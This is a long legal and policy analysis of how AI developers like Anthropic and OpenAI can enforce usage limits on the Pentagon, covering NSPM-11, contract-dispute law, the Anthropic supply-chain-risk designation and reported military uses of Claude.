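One released document suggests that the Pentagon wanted OpenAI models that rarely refuse requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) quotes a clause defining "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that it rejected this language in a draft and that the Pentagon removed it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The February 27 version has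 a section under the same heading, but its text is redacted. The document is therefore decent evidence of what the Pentagon asked for, but not that OpenAI agreed.

Anthropic couldn't monitor or control the Pentagon's use of Claude and relied on its contract. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told a federal appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch" either. In his memo, Amodei rated safeguards like OpenAI's as "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military applications. This was a rough guess about a rival's product, apparently written within hours of news of OpenAI's deal. Fortune (2026) reports that he apologized for the memo.

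His point about missing information doesn't depend on the percentages. It also suggests that a contract has one advantage over a classifier, because it binds officers who know what they are doing and why, which a classifier can only infer. But a contract works only if those officers comply.

Little is public about how Anthropic adapted Claude Gov for government work. When Anthropic announced the Claude Gov models in June 2025, it said they refused less often when working with classified information, understood intelligence and defense documents better, and had passed the same safety testing as its other models. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published their refusal rates or a list of what they still refuse.

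The Pentagon evidently found Claude Gov and its predecessors useful. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Claude is reportedly the department's most widely used frontier model and the only one on its classified systems. OpenAI may have had Claude Gov in mind when it wrote that other labs had reduced or removed their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies, though it named no company.

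*How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Google and xAI removed some model-level restrictions when they joined GenAI.mil, while OpenAI offered the same guarded ChatGPT that civilians use. In its classified agreement that April, Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), which cites reporting by The Information. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, complained publicly that the company "can't veto usage". A safeguard that the customer can have loosened on request may still prevent accidents, but it can't enforce a limit that the customer wants removed.

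### What NSPM-11 demands

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the June memorandum that ordered the revision of Directive 3000.09, applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national-security bodies. They must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that the armed forces depend on. A company's promise never to use a kill switch would not satisfy this requirement, because the company would still be able to use it.

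The text includes an exception for changes that the government knows about and approves, but its scope is unclear. The words "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" directly follow "materially modify", so a strict reader could apply them only to modifications and conclude that a company may never have the power to prevent use of a system, even with the government's consent.

The summary in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* is more lenient. It applies "without prior approval" to disabling, degrading and modifying alike, and does not mention preventing use. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, also applies the approval condition to all three in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*.

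As far as the law permits, agencies must terminate contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memo's policies. The rule also covers subcontractors, so a developer can't avoid it by selling through an integrator. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* notes that a waiver could cover Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that the NSA was using despite the dispute.

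Although the memo doesn't contain the phrase "any lawful use", Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets the termination rule as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The ban on disabling systems is hard to apply to a purely contractual limit, which gives a company no technical means to block anything. But an agency might treat repeated insistence on such limits as the forbidden pattern of conduct.

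The military has serious reasons for the demand. Soldiers who plan an operation around a tool may die if it stops working halfway through. A hacker or a bribed employee might also use any switch that the company can use, and an unannounced change can invalidate the tests a commander relied on. The memo also makes commanders responsible for how their units use AI, which they can hardly accept if a supplier can change the system without telling them.

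*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) recounts that Emil Michael concluded from the Anthropic dispute that the military's rules and policies can't be in private hands. He also told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. The memo orders agencies to update their procurement so that they can quickly adopt models from several suppliers.

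These reasons count more strongly against a sudden or hidden cutoff than against a limit known in advance, because a commander who knows that a model won't select targets without human approval can plan to use something else. In February, Anthropic offered to keep its models available for as long as required and to help with a smooth transition to another provider, but the Pentagon couldn't be sure that every future supplier would be as accommodating. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the standoff as resting partly on "extreme hypotheticals", though armed forces have to plan for unlikely events.

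### From the memo to a contract clause

The memo binds government agencies, so it affects a company mainly through the contracts those agencies write. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law expert at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense in June that she was waiting to see what the termination policy "looks like in a clause". Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, agreed that the wording would be crucial.

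No Pentagon clause on disabling or modifying AI systems appears to have become public by early December. Some details may be secret, because the memo provided for a classified annex within 90 days. In October the Pentagon sent its acquisition leaders guidance on buying AI, but *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes it as supporting Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

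The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing programs for the whole government, came closer to banning built-in limits but later backed off. Its March draft of a standard AI clause barred systems from refusing to produce outputs because of a supplier's discretionary policies, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. The June draft dropped this rule, along with a license for "any lawful Government purpose".

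The final version of the GSA's AI contract clause took effect on October 19. Where it applies, it overrides conflicting company policies and terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. Since the clause mainly concerns protecting government data, it wouldn't obviously cancel a company's ban on surveillance. Even if it did override a company's policy, the supplier would still have to change the model to remove a trained refusal.

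### Can a company-run safety stack comply?

Trained refusals are the easiest safeguard to reconcile with NSPM-11. According to Axios, Anthropic says the Pentagon can test models before deploying them. If the Pentagon then accepts a model, its refusals are a known property of the product, not something the company can switch on later. An agency might still object that the memo requires AI to be "steerable", meaning that someone can shape its internal behavior toward given objectives. The definition doesn't specify whether that should be the developer or the government.

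A blocking classifier that the company runs and updates is much harder to defend. It can prevent a use, and tightening it could degrade a system the Pentagon has already approved. OpenAI's "full discretion" therefore seems incompatible with even the lenient reading, because the company would need the government's approval for changes.

Hosting creates the same difficulty, since any company that runs a server can turn it off. Under the strict reading, the Pentagon might have to run every important model itself, which would make it harder to adopt new commercial models at the pace set out in the memo.

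Anthropic's arrangement, with no kill switch and no remote access, fits the technical demand better than OpenAI's does. Yet the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, and courts have disagreed about whether the exclusion was lawful. Vincent reported in September, three months after the memo, that OpenAI's models were in use on Maven. The redactions make it impossible to tell whether the Pentagon is applying the demand flexibly or OpenAI has less discretion than it announced.

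As a possible compromise, the company could submit its classifier and blocking rules to the Pentagon for testing, get approval for each change, and give commanders an emergency override. The Pentagon would know in advance what the system might block, and the company could still stop many accidental or unauthorized uses by individual analysts. But the company couldn't stop a use that the Pentagon's leaders had decided on, because they could refuse to approve the rule or order commanders to override it.

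The company could also have the classifier record suspicious requests without blocking any. This would comply with NSPM-11 more clearly, since a log doesn't prevent, disable or degrade anything. The log would help enforce a pledge only if someone outside the chain of command could read it and act on it.

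## Detecting a breach and responding to it

A company can't enforce a limit without knowing that a customer has crossed it, and a developer whose model runs on a classified network may never find out. If it does find out, its remedies under US contract law are slow and seldom stop the use.

### Why the company may not know

Under the government's industrial-security rules (32 CFR part 117), a contractor's employee may see classified information only with a security clearance and a need to know it. An engineer who repairs a model on a secret network needs to see its error messages, but usually not a target list the model helped write. If the engineer notices a forbidden use anyway, they can't describe it to colleagues who lack the clearance or the need to know, possibly including the company's lawyers, directors and chief executive. Disclosing classified details of communications intelligence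 to an unauthorized person is a crime under 18 U.S.C. § 798. A standard Pentagon clause (DFARS 252.204-7000) generally requires the contractor to get written approval before releasing even unclassified information about a contract outside the company.

An integrator can also make a breach harder for the developer to detect. When Claude runs inside Palantir's software, Anthropic is entitled only to the information its agreement with Palantir provides for. Secrecy rules may forbid Palantir from sharing the rest, and Palantir has little commercial reason to report its own customer. Monitoring by classifiers helps only if the developer can see the results.

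No standard government contract clause lets a contractor audit how an agency uses what it bought. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for government purchasing, does let officials audit a contractor's records (FAR 52.215-2). A developer could ask for a similar right to audit the agency, or for a senior official to sign a statement every quarter that nobody has used the model for the prohibited purposes. It could also ask that a company reviewer with a security clearance see the usage logs. OpenAI's redacted "System Oversight" section might contain a term of this kind.

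### The Maduro operation

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in Caracas. The Wall Street Journal reported in February, citing people familiar with the matter, that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters relayed the story in *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) but could not immediately verify it. The Pentagon declined to comment to Fox News. The claim that Claude was involved is plausible, but it relies on unnamed sources.

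Claude's role is even less certain. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026) says the report describes "AI-enabled targeting" that helped with the bombing of several sites. That phrase could cover anything from sorting satellite photographs to ranking the sites, and it doesn't establish that Claude chose a target.

Accounts also differ on what Anthropic did afterward. According to Daily Sabah's *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture*, the Journal reported that an Anthropic employee had asked a counterpart at Palantir how the military used Claude. A senior administration official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had raised the matter in a way that implied disapproval, because people had been shot. Anthropic denied this, saying it had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners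 beyond "routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

The accounts might describe the same conversation, if the raid came up during a technical call and Palantir's staff took the remark as a complaint. But the official was speaking during a contract dispute with Anthropic, and Anthropic had an equally strong reason to deny having questioned an operation. The government later cited the episode to support the supply-chain-risk designation. If the official's account is accurate, a single question to a business partner made the Pentagon doubt its supplier, which gives other suppliers a reason not to ask.

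Sources also disagree about what Anthropic could see. An unnamed source told Fox News that the company had visibility into classified and unclassified usage and was confident that all of it complied with the rules. The district court, however, found that Anthropic had no direct view of the Pentagon's use. The source may have meant information from partners rather than direct access. The court's finding is better evidence because neither side disputed it.

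The Pentagon used Claude under negotiated rules, so some journalists were wrong to compare the operation with Anthropic's public usage policy, which prohibits violence and surveillance. The operation probably crossed neither red line, because there is no reported evidence that Claude fired a weapon without human approval or helped to monitor Americans in large numbers. It could still have broken a narrower term, but an outsider couldn't tell without the full negotiated rules and a description of Claude's task.

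### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. The day before, President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but replacing them took months. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that a targeting platform that included Claude helped US forces hit 1,000 targets within 24 hours.

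Claude may therefore have processed information about the school, but no public evidence shows that it did. "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (Outlook India, September 2026).

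Amodei discussed the strike in a Bloomberg interview in June. Manson and Chang (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*, report that he did not know what role Claude had played, explaining that "we don't have access". They add that other executives who sell advanced AI to the military also lack this knowledge. Amodei nevertheless said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies because "a human made that final call, not Claude", as quoted by Amnesty International USA.

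Without knowing what happened, he could rule out a violation only by assuming that an officer had approved the strike. The assumption is reasonable, since nobody has reported that the Pentagon lets a language model launch missiles, but Anthropic could not check it. Even if it is correct, we would still know little about the quality of the approval. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average, but many officers work at once and planners prepare some targets long in advance, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school.

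If Amodei's assumption is right, Anthropic's pledge did not cover the children's deaths. The pledge concerns who decides to attack, not whether the decision is good. If Claude had recommended the school as a target because an old database listed it as a barracks, and an officer had agreed, Anthropic would have kept its pledge. A drone strike that Claude carried out on an empty missile launcher without anyone's approval would have broken the pledge, even if nobody was hurt.

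A pledge to prevent harms like those at Minab would need different terms. It might forbid using a model to recommend targets unless someone had checked recent imagery, or require the Pentagon to tell the developer when an investigation of civilian deaths involved its model. Anthropic's argument that Claude was too unreliable to select and attack targets alone supports such terms, because an unreliable recommendation can also mislead an officer who has little time to check it.

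### Microsoft and Project Nimbus

Microsoft's terms prohibit the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and the company has enforced that limit against a foreign military customer. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic-surveillance agency, stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry.

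Although Microsoft owned the servers, it relied on the press for information about how they were used. In May, it said a review had found no evidence that Israel's military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the August report, it investigated again, checking its own accounts, internal documents and messages. It did not open the customer's files because it had promised customers privacy. Smith said these records supported parts of the reporting, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He also credited the journalists with information Microsoft could not have obtained itself.

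Microsoft could then act because its terms forbade the use, its contract didn't stop it from suspending services, and it controlled the accounts. The surveillance was also easier to detect than some other military uses would be. Years of recorded calls fill thousands of terabytes, which show up in billing records even if nobody listens to a call, whereas a list of targets might take up less space than a photograph. Microsoft's employees had also been protesting for months against its work for the Israeli military. Israel could complain or move its business, but it could not exclude Microsoft from the US government's supply chain.

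The cutoff ended Microsoft's involvement and probably delayed Unit 8200 and cost it some money, but there is no sign that it ended the surveillance program. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and, according to the newspaper's sources, planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud.

Amazon may have had less freedom to do the same. In 2021, Amazon and Google won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. In October 2025, the same three news organizations reported from leaked Israeli government documents that the contract bars both companies from suspending or restricting Israel's use of their services, even if that use violates their terms of service. If the companies cut off access, they would reportedly face financial penalties and a lawsuit.

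Google has said that Israeli ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable-use policy, and that the contract isn't aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work. That statement and the leak could both be accurate, because a contract can require a customer to obey a policy while denying the supplier the right to cut the customer off for breaking it. Google could then document a violation and still have to keep the service running. NSPM-11's requirement that no company be able to prevent the use of a military AI system would put American suppliers in a similar position with their own government.

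### Making a claim against the Pentagon

Suppose a developer sells a model directly to a military command under an ordinary procurement contract that prohibits tracking Americans through purchased data. A newspaper then reports that the command has been doing this for months.

The developer would start by complaining to the contracting officer, the official authorized to act for the government on that contract. Under FAR 33.204, the government's policy is to try to settle disputes at this level. A complaint takes little effort and might work if a few analysts had ignored the rules. But if the command's leaders had approved the program, the officer might reply that the program doesn't count as "tracking" or that its details are classified.

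The next step is a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. FAR 52.233-1(c) defines a claim as a written demand for money, for an adjustment or interpretation of the contract's terms, or for other relief. The developer could therefore ask for a ruling that the contract prohibits the program without seeking money. If it seeks more than $100,000, it must certify that the claim is accurate and made in good faith. The contracting officer then has 60 days to decide or say when a decision will come, and the developer can treat an unreasonable delay as a denial (41 U.S.C. § 7103).

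The developer can appeal to the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals within 90 days or sue in the US Court of Federal Claims within 12 months (41 U.S.C. § 7104). Either route can take years. A developer whose model reached the command through an integrator normally can't use either, because the act gives these rights only to a party to the government contract. It would have to persuade the integrator to bring the claim, or sue the integrator under the contract between them.

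Damages are a poor remedy for this kind of breach because they compensate the developer for lost money, and the command may have paid the full price for every query. The developer could claim that the scandal drove away other customers, but courts often reject such losses as too remote or speculative.

*Bitmanagement Software v. United States* shows how small an award can be. The Navy copied Bitmanagement's 3D-graphics software onto hundreds of thousands of computers without the license-tracking tool that its permission depended on. Bitmanagement sued for copyright infringement, seeking about $86 million. The Court of Federal Claims awarded $154,400, based on what the Navy would have paid for its actual use of the software. The law behind the suit, 28 U.S.C. § 1498(b), provides for compensation but does not let a court order the government to stop infringing.

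A court order would be much more useful to the developer than money, but it is hard to get in a contract case. A developer can sue the government only where a statute allows it. The main statute for contract cases, the Tucker Act (28 U.S.C. § 1491), lets the Court of Federal Claims award money and, after a contracting officer's decision, rule on some disputes that don't involve money. The court might declare that the contract prohibits the surveillance, which would pressure the Pentagon, but it generally can't order an agency to perform a contract.

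Ordinary federal courts can issue injunctions against agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act. However, 5 U.S.C. § 702 preserves limits on this relief in other statutes, and judges often dismiss suits that are essentially about a contract. Anthropic avoided this problem because its case concerned punishment for its speech and the legality of the designation. Its district court victory therefore did not establish that a judge could make the Pentagon obey a usage limit.

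### The duty to keep working

The developer may also have to keep supplying the model during a contract dispute. Trope, in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, explains that 41 U.S.C. § 7103(g) allows agencies to require this, and that FAR 52.233-1(i) requires contractors to "proceed diligently with performance" until the parties resolve the dispute. Trope notes that commercial contracts seldom contain such a duty.

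The basic version of the clause covers only disputes "arising under the contract", which FAR 33.213 distinguishes from disputes "relating to" it. A claim that the government broke its promise may only "relate to" the contract if no other clause provides a remedy. A developer might then argue that a serious breach freed it to stop work, but if it stopped and later lost the argument, it would itself be in breach. The Pentagon can cover these disputes too by using an alternate version of the clause, which DFARS 233.215 tells contracting officers to use when they decide that continued performance is necessary.

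The General Services Administration has used an even clearer term for commercial software, GSAR 552.212-4(w). A supplier that thinks an agency has broken its license may not suspend or revoke the agency's rights unless the contract allows it, and must instead bring a claim and keep performing. A usage policy that relies on suspending violators would be largely ineffective under this term.

Trope thinks these rules help explain Google's conduct during Project Maven. If the usual clauses applied, its employees' objections probably gave Google no right to cancel the work, and stopping would have damaged its performance record, which agencies consult when they award contracts. Letting a contract run out, as Google did, is the safest exit for most contractors, but it can be slow because many contracts let the government extend them without the contractor's consent (FAR 52.217-9).

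The government can exit a contract much more easily. It can end one for its own convenience under FAR 52.249-2, or 52.212-4(l) for commercial products, and pay for the work done so far plus certain costs. It can also terminate for default if the contractor fails to perform, in which case the contractor may have to pay the extra cost of a replacement (FAR 52.249-8). Crowell & Moring note that NSPM-11 mentions both kinds of termination. A developer that refuses a lawful order under an any-lawful-use contract risks termination for default.

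### Prototype agreements

Anthropic's 2025 prototype agreement with the Pentagon falls under 10 U.S.C. § 4022. The FAR and the Contract Disputes Act generally don't apply to such agreements, so the developer has no automatic duty to keep working during a dispute. The parties write their own dispute rules. They could let the developer suspend service after ten days' notice, send disagreements to a senior Pentagon official, or copy the FAR's clause word for word.

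OpenAI's agreement also began as a prototype agreement. OpenAI wrote in February that it could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon violated the terms, "as with any contract". That claim would be too confident for an ordinary federal contract, because the contractor has a duty to keep working. It is more plausible for a prototype agreement, but whether OpenAI could terminate depends on the termination clause.

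A developer that wants to enforce a limit should therefore use the prototype stage to negotiate a right to suspend. If the prototype succeeds, § 4022(f) lets the Pentagon award follow-on production work without a new competition, including through an ordinary procurement contract. Under such a contract, the developer may lose its right to suspend just as the Pentagon starts using the model more widely. If disputes still reached the Court of Federal Claims, the limits on injunctions would probably be the same as for an ordinary contract.

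### When the evidence is a state secret

A developer with a strong claim may still be unable to prove it. The state-secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence from a lawsuit if there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. The Supreme Court set out the procedure in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The head of the department must personally consider the matter and formally invoke the privilege, and the judge then decides whether it applies. If it does, even a party with an overwhelming need for the evidence can't obtain it.

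The Supreme Court applied the privilege to a defense contract in *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011). In 1991 the Navy had terminated two companies' contract for the A-12, a planned stealth aircraft, for default. The companies argued that the government had withheld knowledge of stealth technology they needed to finish the job, but courts could not examine the argument without exposing secrets. The Court left both sides where they were when the suit began. The companies did not have to return about $1.35 billion in payments, but could not recover the further $1.2 billion or so they claimed.

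That outcome might be tolerable in a dispute over money, but it would be close to a defeat for a developer trying to stop a use of its model. If a court could not examine what analysts had asked the model to do and left both sides where they were, the model would keep running. The privilege doesn't end every case. A judge may be able to decide what a clause means from the unclassified contract alone, and lawyers with security clearances can sometimes handle classified evidence in closed proceedings if the government permits it. But a secret espionage contract can be entirely unenforceable in court under a rule from *Totten v. United States* (1876).

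### The November 2026 order on contractors and Congress

Congress can do things that a developer can't. Its committees can demand documents from both the Pentagon and the developer, and some have members and staff who may handle classified information. On November 20, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026), which made it harder for committees to get information from contractors.

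Under this executive order, contractors must immediately notify the White House and their contracting agency of any congressional request about their work or communications with the executive branch. *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* (Higham, 2026) reports that they must also withhold communications that the White House or an agency considers protected by executive privilege, which lets presidents keep some internal deliberations confidential. Agencies must consider terminating the contracts of companies that disobey or barring them from future ones. The order also covers subcontractors. According to Inquisitr's *Trump orders contractors to notify White House before responding to Congress* (2026), agencies must hold the main contractor responsible for its subcontractors' compliance, so a developer can't avoid the order by selling through Palantir.

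The White House argues that agencies won't share sensitive information with contractors who might pass it on. That concern is reasonable for some communications, such as advice to the president about a planned attack. But the order lets the officials whose conduct is under investigation decide, at least at first, what the contractor may hand over. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes government contracts, particularly the Pentagon's, as one of their main targets.

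Suppose a House committee asks OpenAI next February whether a military command has used its model to analyze Americans' location records. OpenAI would have to alert the White House immediately, which could instruct it to withhold its emails with the command, including any in which its engineers objected. The order's stated rule on withholding covers privileged communications. OpenAI might therefore still be free to hand over a purely internal memo or technical log, but a cautious company with a large contract might wait for permission anyway.

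A company that followed such an instruction despite a subpoena would instead risk being held in contempt of Congress. Ahdout (2026), in *Congressional Oversight, Federal Contractors, and the Specter of an Executive Order*, warns that contractors may have to take that risk. Tillipman (2026), in *Trump’s new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress’ oversight authority*, describes a choice between an existential threat to the business now and contempt proceedings later. The threat from the White House is more immediate. Contempt of Congress is a crime under 2 U.S.C. § 192, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute and is unlikely to charge a company for obeying the president. A later administration could bring charges within the usual five-year limit.

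The order may not survive in court. *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* (Will, 2026) quotes Tillipman as calling it "clearly unconstitutional". But until a court blocks it, companies have to plan for the penalties. Tillipman adds that whistleblower law protects people from reprisals for reporting misconduct to Congress, but doesn't protect a contractor from losing its contracts for answering a committee's questions.

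The order leaves other sources of information open. Journalists can still publish leaks like the one that exposed Unit 8200's use of Azure, and a lawsuit can still bring out documents, as Anthropic's did. Congress can also put pressure on the Pentagon directly. Amnesty International USA reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defense authorization bill would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the Minab investigation.

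## What the government can do to a company that refuses

The government can do much more to a developer that refuses to drop a limit than a developer can do when the Pentagon breaks one. It can buy elsewhere, as any customer can, and it can also keep the developer's product out of other companies' work. In early 2026, it took most of the available steps against Anthropic in less than two weeks. Two federal courts then disagreed about whether it had acted lawfully.

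### From the ultimatum to the removal order

On February 24, Dario Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Defense Secretary Hegseth. The government did not dispute Heck's account of the meeting, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he told the company to accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on February 27. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. He did not mention any security problem with the model.

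Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful in the meantime.

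Hegseth posted his own order a little over an hour later. He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with the company. Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

The government completed its formal reasons after the announcement. On March 2, Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Amodei, finished a four-page memo on the risk. Hegseth signed the designation under two laws on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

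On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion. The California court dates the order to March 5.

### The two lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the two laws under which it was designated have different routes of review. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company designated under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged its FASCSA designation there. It challenged the president's order, the ban on contractors and the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (section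 3252) before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

Lin blocked all three measures on March 26 while the case continued. If the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, she wrote, it "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called her decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from moving to other suppliers (Lin, 2026).

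The D.C. Circuit, however, refused on April 8 to suspend the FASCSA designation. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the court accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But the judges gave more weight to keeping courts out of the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers "during an active military conflict", the war with Iran. Since the spring, therefore, civilian agencies and contractors with no defense work have been able to keep using Claude, but the Pentagon has still been able to exclude it.

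Anthropic also asked the Pentagon to reconsider, without success. On June 4 it informed the D.C. Circuit of the Pentagon's decision, according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Later that month the court combined a second petition from Anthropic with the first.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon was replacing Claude. Its 180-day period for doing so ended in early September, a few weeks before it expected to finish moving classified work to other suppliers.

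### How far each measure reaches

The government's announcements in February ran several measures together, but they differ enormously in how many customers they can take from a company.

| Measure | Who has to stop using the model | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to buy | The agency that declines | Lawful, unless the agency is punishing protected speech |
| Ending a contract | The agency that ends it | Lawful on the same condition |
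| President's order | All federal agencies | Blocked by the California court |
| Section 3252 designation | The Pentagon and its contractors, in national-security systems | Struck down by the California court |
| FASCSA designation | The Pentagon and its contractors, in all work for the Pentagon | In force |
| Ban on contractors' business | Every military contractor, in everything it does | Struck down by the California court |
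| Defense Production Act order | Nobody, since it makes the company supply the model | Threatened but never used |

### Declining to buy, or ending a contract

The government has broad freedom to choose its suppliers. Even Judge Lin, who ruled against the government on nearly everything, called the Pentagon "undisputedly free" to pick the AI vendor it wanted. The government can also end most contracts for its own convenience, and since June NSPM-11 has directed agencies to do so over a "pattern of conduct" that conflicts with its policies.

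The main limit on the government is the First Amendment. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government may not terminate a contractor merely for criticizing it on a matter of public concern. The contractor must show that its speech was a substantial reason for the decision. The government still wins if it proves that it would have done the same anyway, or that its needs as a customer outweigh the contractor's right to speak. An agency that quietly buys another model because it dislikes Anthropic's terms would probably win easily under this test.

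The government's own view of the limit is less clear. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not say yes or no.

The direct cost to Anthropic was small, because its Pentagon agreement could bring in only a tiny fraction of its revenue. It is unclear when that agreement ended. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, but government lawyers later argued in California that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts.

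The president's order extended the refusal to buy from Anthropic across the whole government. The Treasury, the State Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and five other civilian agencies issued orders to stop using Claude, most of them within hours. A partner that had a multimillion-dollar annual contract with Anthropic switched from Claude to another model for its Food and Drug Administration work.

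Lin found President Trump's order unlawful because it punished speech and gave Anthropic no chance to respond, but she rejected Anthropic's broader claim that the president had no power to give such an order. If a president told agencies to stop using a model and gave sober security reasons that the evidence supported, the order might therefore survive a court challenge.

### Designation under section 3252

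In 2010 Congress passed the law that became section 3252 because it feared that foreign suppliers could slip malicious code into military systems. The statute lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier if there is a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national-security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. The secretary must also find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must explain the decision to Congress.

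Michael argued in his memo that Anthropic met this definition because its restrictions went beyond the law and so gave it an "operational veto". Lin disagreed. She read the statute as covering covert acts such as hacking, not a supplier's open insistence on a contract term. She added that the definition would restrict nothing if any supplier the Pentagon found arrogant or difficult to trust counted as an adversary.

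The Pentagon also failed to follow required procedures. Its own regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, provided it instead. Hegseth's six identical notices to congressional committees did not discuss any less intrusive measure. The government conceded procedural errors but argued that they had made no difference. A more careful secretary could avoid these errors, so Lin's reading of "adversary" would protect a future target more than her findings on procedure would.

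A valid section 3252 designation would shut a company out of less business than Hegseth's announcement implied. It would apply only to national-security systems, which include those used for intelligence, for commanding forces and in weapons, but not routine office systems. A contractor would have to keep Claude out of software that directs drones, but this statute would not stop it from using Claude in the Pentagon's payroll software. The statute also does not let the secretary bind other agencies.

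### Designation under FASCSA

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which Congress passed in 2018, is stricter on suppliers. Section 4713 of Title 41 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) covers information technology in general, so it can apply to payroll software too. It lets the head of an agency direct contractors to exclude a supplier from their work for that agency. According to MeriTalk, the designation blocks contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts.

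FASCSA also defines supply-chain risk more broadly than section 3252 does. It covers acts by "any person" rather than "an adversary", and its list of dangers ends with "otherwise manipulate" rather than "otherwise subvert". The D.C. Circuit's majority held that "manipulate" doesn't require a bad motive. On that reading, a patriotic company that openly designs its product to refuse certain orders could still be a supply-chain risk, because the refusal might deny the Pentagon use of its own system.

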